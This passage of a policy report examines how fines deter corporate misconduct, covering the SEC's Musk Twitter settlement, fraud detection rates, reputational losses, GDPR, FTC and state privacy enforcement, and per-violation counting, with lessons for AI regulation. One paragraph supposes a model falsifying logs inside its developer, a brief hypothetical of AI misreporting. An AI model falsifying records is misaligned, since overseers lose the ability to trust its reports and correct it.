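Musk's second case, like the sweeps, was about late reporting, but it involved far more money. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026), Musk's trust passed 5% of Twitter's shares on 14 March 2022. The rule then gave ten days to disclose this, and Musk disclosed it on 4 April, eleven days late. During those eleven days, the trust bought more than $500 million of shares. Twitter's share price rose 27% on the day of the disclosure.

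According to the trades listed in the complaint, the trust bought about 13.2 million shares between 25 March and 1 April at an average of about $39. At $49.97, the price at the end of the day of disclosure, those shares would have cost about $144 million more, which is close to the SEC's estimate that the delay saved $150 million. Both figures are based on the assumption that the price would have jumped as far if Musk had reported on time. That is uncertain, because the stake grew from just over 7% to more than 9% during the delay.

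In its complaint, the SEC alleges that Musk and his wealth manager both understood the rule, and that neither sought legal advice until 1 April although the broker had repeatedly suggested it. Musk has said the delay was inadvertent. The SEC calls the rule "a strict liability statute", so it did not need to settle whether the delay was intentional. If a court had accepted the $150 million as a gain, it could have imposed a first-tier penalty of that size without finding anything about Musk's state of mind, and disgorgement could have doubled the total.

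Musk's lawyer said the SEC asked in December 2024 for more than $200 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026). The SEC sued the following month, days before the change of president. In May 2026 it dropped its demand for disgorgement and settled for $1.5 million, 1% of the alleged saving. The trust pays without admitting the allegations, and the claim against Musk personally ends. Federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the deal on 8 July despite "significant misgivings", according to Stempel's *US judge approves Elon Musk settlement with SEC despite misgivings, 'red flags'*.

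The SEC defended the $1.5 million settlement with Elon Musk as the largest penalty ever for this type of violation. It said it had not historically obtained disgorgement in such cases and cited the cost and risk of appeals, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’* (2026). The judge replied that the comparison "obscures the whole story", since Musk had allegedly saved $150 million (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*). The judge also asked whether Musk, a former adviser to President Trump, had received special treatment. The SEC denied any collusion.

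A $1.5 million fine on a $150 million gain is too small to deter, even if the offender is certain to pay it. The SEC settled for that amount although the law tied the maximum penalty to the gain and allowed a fine about a hundred times larger. It also had public evidence of the dates and a strict liability rule, so it did not have to prove intent. Neither the low cap that worries critics of the AI laws nor an intent requirement explains the small fine.

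### How many frauds come to light

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are detected. The estimate uses the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and regulators looked at them closely, so frauds that had begun under Andersen were much more likely to come to light than frauds at similar companies with other auditors.

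Suppose the same share of companies, f, was committing fraud in both groups. If the chance of detection was d for ordinary companies and a higher figure, D, for former Andersen clients, then the rates of fraud that investigators uncovered were f × d and f × D. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown f:

(f × d) / (f × D) = d / D ≈ 1/3

If the scrutiny after Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed every fraud at its clients, about one third of corporate frauds are normally detected. The share is lower if some of those frauds stayed hidden even then. This method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, it overstates how much fraud stays hidden. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a plausible range of 7% to 14%.

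If a violation has a one-in-three chance of being detected, disgorgement plus a penalty equal to the gain is too small to deter it. A company that expects to make $10 million from a single violation would pay $20 million if caught, or about $6.7 million on average. Disgorgement plus the threefold penalty for insider trading would raise the average to $13.3 million. Both averages assume that the SEC brings and wins every case it could and always gets the maximum penalty.

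Most detected frauds don't come to light through the SEC. In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the same three economists looked at reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The SEC uncovered about 7% of them and employees about 17%.

### What a scandal costs beyond the fine

A company that misleads investors usually loses far more in market value than it pays in penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. They added up the fall in each company's share price on the days when the news came out, then subtracted the part that reversed the inflation caused by the false accounts and the part that reflected legal penalties. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that investors now expected lower sales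 and more expensive credit.

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents from expected legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. A weakness of the method is that the reputation figure includes anything Karpoff and colleagues failed to measure. If a fraud was hiding a failing product, for example, part of that figure reflects the bad product rather than lost trust.

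Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, could separate the fine from reputational damage more cleanly because British regulators at the time normally said nothing about a case until they had finished it, then announced the violation and the fine together. Any fall in the company's market value beyond the fine was therefore a fair measure of reputational damage. Across a few dozen cases from the 2000s and early 2010s, that damage was about nine times the fine.

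Share prices fell when a company had harmed its customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, prices did not fall and may even have risen slightly. This makes sense if a firm's reputation is how its trading partners expect to be treated. Savers have a reason to leave a bank if they learn that it cheated other savers, but usually not if they learn that it failed to report its trades to the regulator.

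This difference greatly affects how large a fine must be. If a scandal also costs a company R in reputation, the condition becomes p × (F + R) ≥ G. In the earlier example of a $10 million gain and a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine and the reputational loss must total $40 million. A fine of about $4.7 million is enough if the company loses $7.50 in reputation for every dollar of fine, but the fine must be $40 million if it loses no reputation. The ratio is an average, so no company could rely on it, but it suggests that fines large enough to deter consumer fraud could be several times too small for conduct that endangers the public.

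This matters for frontier AI because the people most at risk from a catastrophe may never have bought anything from the developer. A company that skips a safety test or reports an incident late may lose no customers, in which case the legal penalty has to provide all the deterrence.

### How far the third-party result goes

The British sample is small, and the group of cases with third-party victims is even smaller, so a moderate loss of reputation could have gone undetected. Most of the companies were in finance. The third-party offences were often technical failures that the public hardly noticed, and none was a disaster.

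Evidence from outside finance is similar, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to British banks. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied listed US companies that broke environmental law between 1980 and 2000. Their share prices fell by about as much as the companies paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so little or none of the fall reflected lost reputation.

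A very large accident might be different. The oil company BP lost about half its market value, or roughly $100 billion, within ten weeks of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, though some of the share price recovered later. The spill eventually cost BP more than $65 billion, so legal bills and clean-up explain most of the fall, although investors could only guess at the total in 2010. A loss of reputation may also have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the fall.

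AI developers also differ from oil companies and banks in a way that could weaken the result. Savers learn nothing about their own accounts from a bank's failure to report trades. But when a model falsifies logs inside the company that built it, customers are often paying for a closely related model, and they might well worry that it will do the same to them. The developer could then lose sales even if no customer was harmed, but only if the incident became public.

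### Repeat offenders and fewer cases

Evidence on repeat offenders is patchy. In November 2011 The New York Times reviewed 15 years of SEC cases and found at least 51, involving 19 Wall Street firms, in which a firm had broken an anti-fraud law it had earlier promised not to break. Large banks do so much business that some repeats are likely even if they take the rules seriously, and the count doesn't show whether firms that paid more were less likely to reoffend. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026) describes a more recent example, an SEC settlement that month over a failure to fix money-laundering controls already found deficient.

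The chance of facing the SEC at all has fallen since 2024. Its fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | All SEC actions | Actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries | Settlements from those companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | 80 | $1.5 billion |
| 2025 | 456 | 56 | About $800 million |
| 2026 | 348 | 16 | $184 million |

The figures for companies come from a database that Cornerstone Research and New York University have kept since fiscal 2010, and 2026 is the lowest year in it by a wide margin. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that the median settlement fell from $4 million to $1 million in a year. Of the defendants that settled, 63% paid anything, compared with an average of 92% between 2017 and 2025. Disgorgement and interest from these companies came to $1 million. Across all defendants, the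 SEC (2026) reports obtaining $343 million in civil penalties, down from about $1.3 billion the year before, not counting an old Ponzi case.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says the agency no longer judges itself by the number of cases. It has concentrated on fraud, which takes longer to investigate, and two thirds of its standalone actions in 2026 named at least one individual. Charging individuals could deter more than the totals suggest, since executives can't pass on to shareholders a ban on serving as a director. But among just 1,000 large companies, the rate Dyck and colleagues estimate would mean about 100 committing fraud in any year. The SEC brought 16 cases against listed companies of every size.

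In April 2026 the SEC disclosed for the first time how many matters it had closed without action in a year. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) reports 1,095 such closures in fiscal 2025, against 303 standalone actions, so the SEC brought a case in a little over a fifth of the matters it resolved. That share is a rough value for the "case brought" factor in the chance of paying, but it is probably too low for real violations because some of the closed matters will have involved no wrongdoing.

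A company that breaks the rules now can't be sure that the SEC's approach to enforcement will be the same when the violation comes to light. The SEC usually has five years to seek penalties, but since 2021 it has had ten years to seek disgorgement if the violation involved scienter, so a company that commits deliberate fraud in 2026 could still have to give up the profit in 2036.

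## What does data protection enforcement show?

Unlike the state AI laws, European data protection law bases its maximum fines on turnover, so it is a good test of whether a high maximum changes how rich companies behave. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and regulators have since fined Meta and TikTok hundreds of millions of euros at a time. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and its regulators mostly rely on per-violation fines, yet it has imposed the largest privacy penalty in the world.

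### How regulators set a GDPR fine

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two ceilings on fines. The lower ceiling is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and covers late notice of a data breach, poor security and other organisational failures. The upper ceiling is €20 million or 4%, and covers violations of the basic principles, of people's rights or of the rules on sending data abroad. Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* puts disobeying a regulator's order in the 4% group, so a company that ignores an order can face a larger fine than it did for the original violation.

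*Article 83 General conditions for imposing administrative fines* also lists the factors regulators must weigh when choosing an amount below the ceiling, including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional or negligent, whether the company had broken the rules before, and how well it cooperated. Profit from the breach is only one of many factors, so the fine does not have to exceed it. When France's regulator, the CNIL, fined Google in 2025, it treated the profit as an aggravating factor without putting a figure on it, according to the CNIL's *Deliberation of restricted committee No SAN-2025-004 of 1 September 2025* (2025).

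Regulators don't have to explain how they calculate fines either. In the CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021), an earlier Google case, the committee relied on an EU competition ruling that "it is important to avoid that fines are easily predictable by economic operators". A company that can predict its fine can compare it with its expected profit, and a published per-violation cap makes that comparison easy.

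### Fault without a guilty manager

For several years it was unclear whether a regulator could fine a company under the GDPR without proving fault. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). Berlin's data protection regulator had fined Deutsche Wohnen, a landlord, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A German court had thrown the case out because German law required the regulator to attribute the offence to a particular manager. The EU court ruled that a regulator can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach (Pingen, 2024, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*), but that the person responsible can be anyone acting on the company's behalf.

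The standard of fault is low. According to a summary by IEU Monitoring, a company is at fault if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realised this. Its managers need not have known anything. In the earlier example, where an engineer knew about the falsified logs and a lawyer knew the deadline, a European regulator could ask whether a company in that position could have been unaware of the breach, without arguing that the two employees' knowledge should be combined. A company that misread a genuinely unclear rule still has some protection.

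Previous fines make fault easy to show. The CNIL found Google negligent in 2025 largely because it had already fined the company over cookies. In 2021 it had gone further and called Google's breach deliberate, citing a letter in which CNIL staff had told the company what to change.

ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, mishandled the data of 350,000 customers. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner based on the turnover of the whole corporate group, but the trial court looked only at ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000, according to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*. In February 2025 the EU court held that group turnover sets the maximum fine. The actual fine must also reflect the real economic capacity of the company that receives it, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”*. A group therefore can't lower the maximum by putting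 a risky activity into a small subsidiary, a weakness of fines described earlier, although collecting from that subsidiary may still be hard.

### Fines on Meta and TikTok

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta and TikTok that is Ireland, whose Data Protection Commission has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. The shares below are approximate. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, doesn't publish full accounts, so its revenue figures come from press reports.

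| Irish fine | Amount | Share of the group's revenue in the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp (Meta), 2021, unclear privacy information | €225 million | 0.3% |
| Instagram (Meta), 2022, children's contact details | €405 million | 0.3% |
| Meta, 2023, data transfers to the US | €1.2 billion | 1.1% |
| TikTok, 2023, children's accounts | €345 million | 0.4% |
| Meta, 2024, a 2018 data breach | €251 million | 0.2% |
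| TikTok, 2025, data transfers to China | €530 million | 0.4% |

Even the record fine of €1.2 billion was little more than a quarter of the maximum, which is 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. The fines are still large, and nobody outside the companies can say whether they exceed the gains from the violations.

By April 2026 Ireland had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, of the €4.04 billion it had imposed in data protection fines, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. Most of that came from a single €17 million fine on Meta, and the rest came mainly from Irish public bodies and smaller organisations, such as Slane Credit Union, which paid €5,000. Meta and TikTok have appealed against every other fine.

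The fines counted in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) are not yet due. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. WhatsApp's fine was still under appeal more than four and a half years after the decision. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, and assuming no interest, a delay that long reduces a fine's present value by more than a third. In France, by contrast, an appeal to the top administrative court doesn't suspend the penalty.

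A small Irish fine against Twitter is the closest parallel to a penalty for reporting an AI incident late. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' private tweets public. An outside contractor received a report of the bug on 26 December 2018 and alerted Twitter's US company on 29 December. Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible, did not learn of it until 7 January and notified the regulator the next day. The GDPR gives companies 72 hours to report a breach after they become aware of it. The Irish regulator decided that Twitter's Irish company should have known by 3 January at the latest, because Twitter's own failure to pass on the news had caused the delay. It fined the company €450,000, which Twitter paid.

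That reading of "aware" closes much of the loophole in deadlines that run from discovery. But the €450,000 fine was less than 1% of the maximum under the 2% ceiling, and German regulators had argued for between about €7 million and €22 million. Still, a notification duty is useful mainly for the routine reporting it produces, and the GDPR does reasonably well at that. The Irish regulator received 7,781 valid breach notifications in 2024, up 11% in a year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC imposed fines of €652 million in 2024* (2025). Nobody knows how many breaches companies did not report.

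### Did the high ceilings change conduct?

Websites reacted to the GDPR before regulators had issued any large fine. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, many of which collect visitors' data. In the week after the law took effect, use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. By the end of 2018 overall use had recovered, but use of advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely, was still lower. The most likely explanation is that the maximum fine frightened companies for a few months and only scrutiny kept the effect going, though the rebound may also reflect suppliers making their own products comply.

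Many companies also complied only in appearance. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 of the most visited British websites and found that about 12% met minimal legal conditions. In a small accompanying experiment, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised the share of people who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points, which gives sites an incentive to hide it.

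A fine may also lower a company's share price. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, found that companies lost about 1% of their value on average in the three days after a fine, usually far more than the fine. That fits the British evidence that companies suffer reputational losses when they wrong their own customers. But the sample was small, and a 1% drop is hard to distinguish from ordinary weekly price movements.

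Meta's response to a €390 million fine in December 2022 is clearer evidence. Meta had argued that its contract with users allowed it to show them personalised adverts without asking for consent. The Irish regulator rejected this and gave the company three months to comply. In April 2023 Meta instead claimed a "legitimate interest" in personalised adverts and kept showing them. In July the EU's top court rejected that argument too, and Norway's regulator banned the practice. Meta carried on, so Norway fined it a million kroner (about €90,000) a day from mid-August.

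At the end of October, European regulators extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area, where Meta earned a large part of its revenue. Within days, Meta announced that users could either consent to personalised adverts or pay for a version without them. It had already said in August that it would move to consent, so the October decision doesn't fully explain the change. But Meta had responded to the €390 million fine with a new legal argument, whereas the court ruling and the bans led it to change what users saw. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the new choice under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

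### Google and the cookie button

Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, often to track people for advertising. French law requires consent for most of them. Cookie rules come from a separate EU directive, so the one-stop shop doesn't apply. The CNIL could therefore act against Google without waiting for Ireland's regulator, and it did so three times in five years.

| Decision | Fine | What the order required | What Google changed |
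|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | €100 million | Tell visitors to google.fr what cookies are for and how to refuse them | Rewrote its banner on time, without a simple refusal button |
| December 2021 | €150 million | Make refusing as easy as accepting on google.fr and youtube.com | Added one-click refusal in 2022, in France first and then across Europe |
| September 2025 | €325 million | Get consent for adverts placed among Gmail messages, and explain that opening an account means accepting advertising cookies | Had already added a refusal button to account creation and redesigned the adverts in 2023 |

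Each fine was about 0.1% or less of the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent. The 2025 fine was about 5% of the legal maximum.

The first order set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after three months. Google rewrote its banner in time, and the CNIL closed the order in April 2021. In February, while the CNIL was still checking the banner, its secretary general had written to Google that refusing must be as easy as accepting and that the company should put an "I refuse" button next to "I accept". The letter went beyond the order, as the CNIL acknowledged. Google replied that the order did not cover its consent mechanism, and it did not add the button.

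The CNIL gave every website until 1 April 2021 to make refusing cookies easy, and by its count hundreds of thousands complied. Google still didn't have a button for refusing them when inspectors checked on 1 June, and the CNIL fined it a second time on 31 December.

The second case allows a rough comparison of the fine with the gain. In 2020 the CNIL estimated from public figures that France contributed €580 million to €640 million a year to Alphabet's profit. Alphabet's worldwide profit had roughly doubled by 2021, which would put the French share at about €1.2 billion. If the missing button raised the share of visitors who consented by 22 points, as in the experiment, and a visitor who refuses is worth half as much to Google as one who consents, the missing button was worth about 11% of French profit, or €130 million a year. The assumption that refusal halves a visitor's value is a guess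 and probably overstates the gain, since search adverts depend mostly on what people type.

The €150 million fine was therefore probably at least as large as a year's gain in France. But Google also left out the button in other European countries, where the CNIL had no authority, and it couldn't have known the amount in advance. If the fine had matched the previous one, €100 million, Google would have profited.

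The daily charge was too small to explain the change alone. At €100,000 a day, defying the second order for a year would have cost Google €36.5 million, far less than the estimated gain. Yet Google added an "Only allow essential cookies" button, and the CNIL closed the case in July 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed CNIL investigation into Google cookies policy compliance with Data Protection Act*. Defiance would also have exposed Google to another fine, for disobeying an order, with a 4% ceiling. Once Google had built the button for France, it had little reason to withhold it elsewhere, especially with other regulators watching. According to Techzine's *Google’s cookie tracking can now be rejected with a single click*, the company planned to offer it to all its European users.

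According to GRC Report's *Closing of Injunction Against Google LLC and GOOGLE IRELAND LIMITED*, the CNIL didn't certify that the new banners were lawful in every respect when it closed the second order. The order covered two websites but not the steps for creating a Google account, where refusing personalised advertising cookies was harder than accepting them until October 2023. Google fixed this after the privacy group noyb complained and the CNIL began inspections, but before any penalty for it. By then, more than 74 million accounts had gone through a flawed process, according to the CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025).

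The third order gave Google six months to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay for each of two Google companies. Google has appealed (Newman, 2026, *Google seeks to overturn record French €325M privacy fine*). Its appeal over the Gmail adverts looks less likely to succeed since 16 October 2026, when France's top administrative court upheld a €50 million fine on the telecoms company Orange for the same practice. The court also held that Orange broke the cookie rules by reading cookies after users had withdrawn consent, even if it never used the data (Musset, 2026, *Publicités et cookies*).

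Over five years, Google made the changes that orders required and was slow to make others. The wording of a regulator's order can matter more than the size of the accompanying fine.

### The first violation is free

The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, polices privacy mainly through a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of that ban. It can seek a civil penalty, now up to $53,088 per violation, if the company broke an earlier FTC order, broke a specific FTC rule with actual or fairly implied knowledge, or did something it knew the FTC had already condemned in a litigated case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of making first offenders return money they gained. The expected penalty for a first offence is therefore close to zero for most deceptive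 privacy practices, however likely the FTC is to find out.

An FTC order makes later fines possible. Google signed one in 2011 over its social network Buzz. A year later it paid $22.5 million, about 0.06% of its annual revenue, because it had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it wouldn't track them with advertising cookies and then did so. The FTC could collect that fine only because of the Buzz order.

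Facebook signed an FTC order in 2012, after the agency accused it of telling users that their information was private and then sharing it, but it paid no fine. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading people about how much control they had over their data. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, or 9% of its 2018 revenue, more than twice what a 4% ceiling like the GDPR's would have allowed. The per-violation cap allowed a fine that large because Facebook had so many users.

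Facebook's shares rose almost 2% on the day in July when newspapers reported the size of the fine, adding about twice that amount to the company's market value. The likely reason is that Facebook had already told investors in April to expect a fine of up to $5 billion, so the news mostly removed the risk of something worse. Commentators instead took the rise as proof that the penalty was too small. Like Tesla's investors in 2018, Facebook's probably cared more about restrictions on the business than about the fine.

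The new order runs for 20 years. It requires Facebook to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, review each new product for privacy risks, and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter. He is personally liable if a certificate is false. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the advertising business unchanged and gave executives immunity without a proper investigation of their role.

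Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company of breaking the 2020 version of its privacy order, citing gaps that an independent assessor had found, and proposed banning it from making money from the data of people under 18. Meta disputed the accusations and went to court. The FTC's $5 billion penalty led Meta to build a large compliance department. It is harder to say whether the penalty changed how much data Facebook collects, because nobody outside the company measured collection before and after.

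### Two tiers in California, billions in Texas

California's privacy law, the first broad one in any US state, allows fines for a first violation and doesn't require intent. The maximum was originally $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional or involved a child the company knew to be under 16. Inflation adjustments have since raised these limits to $2,663 and $7,988.

Until 2023, California's attorney general had to give companies 30 days to fix a privacy violation before seeking a penalty. Sephora, the cosmetics chain, got such a notice in 2021 because it was selling customers' data without telling them and ignoring opt-out signals from their browsers. It didn't fix the problem in time and paid $1.2 million in 2022. Companies that fixed the problem within 30 days paid nothing, so they had little financial reason to comply before they got a notice.

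The state's separate privacy agency, which also enforces the law, applied the base tier to each affected customer when it fined Honda $632,500 in March 2025. The fine was partly for demanding too much information from people who wanted to stop the company selling their data. The agency counted 153 customers at $2,500 each, for a total of $382,500, and added $250,000 for other breaches. Counting each customer works well when the company has a record of everyone it turned away. The fine was small compared with Honda's revenue, but shortening the web form would also have cost the company little.

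Texas has a stronger version of the same method. Its biometric law allows a civil penalty of up to $25,000 each time a company captures someone's face, fingerprint or voiceprint without consent, and only the attorney general can sue. The state argued that Facebook had done this for years by scanning uploaded photos to suggest whom to tag. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years, about 1% of one year's revenue. That equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations, while Facebook had millions of users in Texas. A trial could have produced a penalty too large for any court to uphold, which is one reason to settle.

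In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. Forty other states had jointly settled location-tracking claims against Google for $391.5 million in 2022. Texas may have obtained more because it sued alone and sought per-violation penalties for several kinds of conduct.

Neither settlement clearly shows a fine changing a company's conduct. Meta had switched off face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, after settling a large class action under the Illinois biometric law and three months before Texas sued. Google said its settlement concerned old claims and required no new changes to its products. Better evidence came in October 2024, when Meta began testing face recognition again, this time to catch scam adverts that use celebrities' faces. Reuters reported that the test left out Texas and Illinois,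 along with the EU, Britain and South Korea. The risk of large penalties had kept the product out of two states, even for a use that many people would welcome.

### What made companies change

French cookie cases allow a comparison of fines that differed greatly in size but came with similar orders. The CNIL fined Facebook €60 million at the same time as Google's second fine and ordered it to make refusing cookies easier within three months, and Facebook complied by July 2022, according to Arab News' *France closes ‘cookies’ case against Facebook* (2022). The CNIL also fined Microsoft €60 million over its search engine, Bing, and threatened to charge it €60,000 a day. It closed that order within five months, as it reported in *Closure of the injunction issued against MICROSOFT IRELAND OPERATIONS LIMITED* (2023). Voodoo, a mobile game publisher, was fined €3 million and threatened with €20,000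 a day, and it also complied, according to GRC Report's *CNIL Closes Injunction Against VOODOO for Violation of French Data Protection Act*.

The fines differ by a factor of fifty if Google's €150 million is included, yet all four companies complied. Size therefore explains compliance poorly in these cases, though all four fines were large enough to get a board's attention. The orders were more alike, as each named a specific fault, set a three-month deadline and required something that an inspector could check by opening a browser or an app. The fixes were also cheap to build. These cases provide little evidence about whether a fine and an order would get a company to do something expensive that is hard to see from outside.

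A daily charge works only on a company that expects to pay it. In October 2022 the CNIL fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet for a face-recognition service, €20 million. It also ordered Clearview to stop collecting French residents' pictures and delete those it had, with a charge of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply after two months. In spring 2023 the CNIL charged it a further €5.2 million for failing to comply. Clearview has no office or customers in the EU and says the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

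The quickest change came without a fine. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, citing a lack of information for users, no clear legal basis for training on personal data, and no age check. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later with a new privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and a question about users' ages. The regulator had asked for fairly modest changes, and the harder question of whether the training was lawful stayed open. But OpenAI was losing Italian users every day, and an appeal would not have postponed that loss for five years.

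Such a threat has to be credible, and Meta's largest case shows how it can disappear. In May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States within about five months. Meta had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it lost the right to make these transfers, and the fine was small by comparison. In July, before the deadline, the EU and the United States adopted a new agreement that made the transfers lawful again. Meta kept sending the data and appealed against the fine.

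## How far can a small fine grow when violations are counted separately?

As Meta's case in Washington State showed, how violations are counted can matter far more than the maximum fine for each one. Suppose a company leaves a server unprotected for 30 days, and the server holds 4,000 documents with the personal details of 200,000 users. The law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation but doesn't define a violation.

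| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each day | 30 | $75,000 |
| Each document | 4,000 | $10 million |
| Each user | 200,000 | $500 million |

If the company saved $1 million by skipping the security work and has a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine must be at least $4 million to cancel the gain. Counting incidents or days gives a maximum far below that, and counting users gives one 125 times as high. Counting documents gives a high enough maximum only by luck, because if the company had kept the same details in one spreadsheet, the maximum would be $2,500.

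### Illinois and the fingerprint scans

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023). These sums are damages, but victims don't have to prove any loss, so the total depends on the number of violations, as it does with a civil penalty.

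Latrina Cothron, a manager at the burger chain White Castle, sued because staff had to scan a fingerprint to open their pay stubs and computers. She alleged that the company didn't ask for consent until 2018, ten years after the law took effect. White Castle argued that any violation had happened only once, in 2008, so she had sued too late. The way violations were counted therefore affected the deadline for suing as well as how much the company might owe.

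In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* that every fingerprint scan without consent, and every transmission to the outside firm that checked the prints, was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that claims by up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. That is about 1,800 violations per worker at the negligent rate, or 360 at the higher one. With one violation per worker, the total would have been $9.5 million or $47.5 million.

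The majority reasoned that a company without consent for the first scan would have little incentive to start complying if later scans carried no penalty. The dissenters thought that a worker loses control of a fingerprint only once, just as you can disclose your middle name to someone only once, however often you repeat it. Both arguments are sound, because the first is about the company's incentive to stop and the second is about the harm to the worker.

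The majority added that judges could award less than the maximum, since it found no sign in the law that the legislature wanted to destroy businesses. It also invited the legislature to clarify the rule. That discretion soon affected a case against the railway company BNSF, in which a jury had found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations and the judge had multiplied them by $5,000 to reach $228 million. After the White Castle ruling, the judge threw out that amount and ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 a worker.

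In August 2024 Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) so that a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the amendment to cases already pending because it changed only the available damages, not what the law prohibits, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

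The new counting rule makes the total much easier to predict, but it brings back the problem that worried the majority. A company that has scanned a worker's finger once without consent owes no more if it scans that finger every day for ten years. Counting one violation per person per year would have kept the total manageable and still given the company a reason to stop.

### How the FCC counted location data

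The FCC's 2024 forfeitures against phone carriers came from a scandal over Securus, a prison telephone company. Securus let police look up the location of almost any mobile phone if they uploaded a warrant or similar document. A Missouri sheriff got locations by uploading papers such as a health insurance policy instead. The New York Times reported this in May 2018, but the carriers kept selling location data to other firms for months afterward.

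The FCC gave AT&T 30 days after the report to fix its safeguards and then treated each firm that still had access to the data as a separate continuing violation. There were 84 of them. It charged $40,000 for the first day of each violation and $2,500 for each later day, then added 25% because of the seriousness of the conduct and the risk to customers:

84 × $40,000 + 16,981 × $2,500 = $45,812,500

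$45,812,500 × 1.25 = $57,265,625

The 16,981 later days, inferred from the total, average about 202 per firm. Under the formula, the fine jumps on the first day, then grows until the company stops.

AT&T argued that it had committed at most one violation, the failure to have reasonable safeguards. Congress had capped the penalty for "any single act or failure to act" at $1 million, or $2,048,915 after adjusting for inflation. The FCC replied that it could have counted the violations in ways that would have led to a much larger fine.

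| What the FCC could have counted for AT&T | Violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, at the statutory maximum | 1 | $2.05 million |
| Each firm with access, at the rates it used | 84 | $57.3 million |
| Each firm with access, at the statutory maximum | 84 | $172 million |
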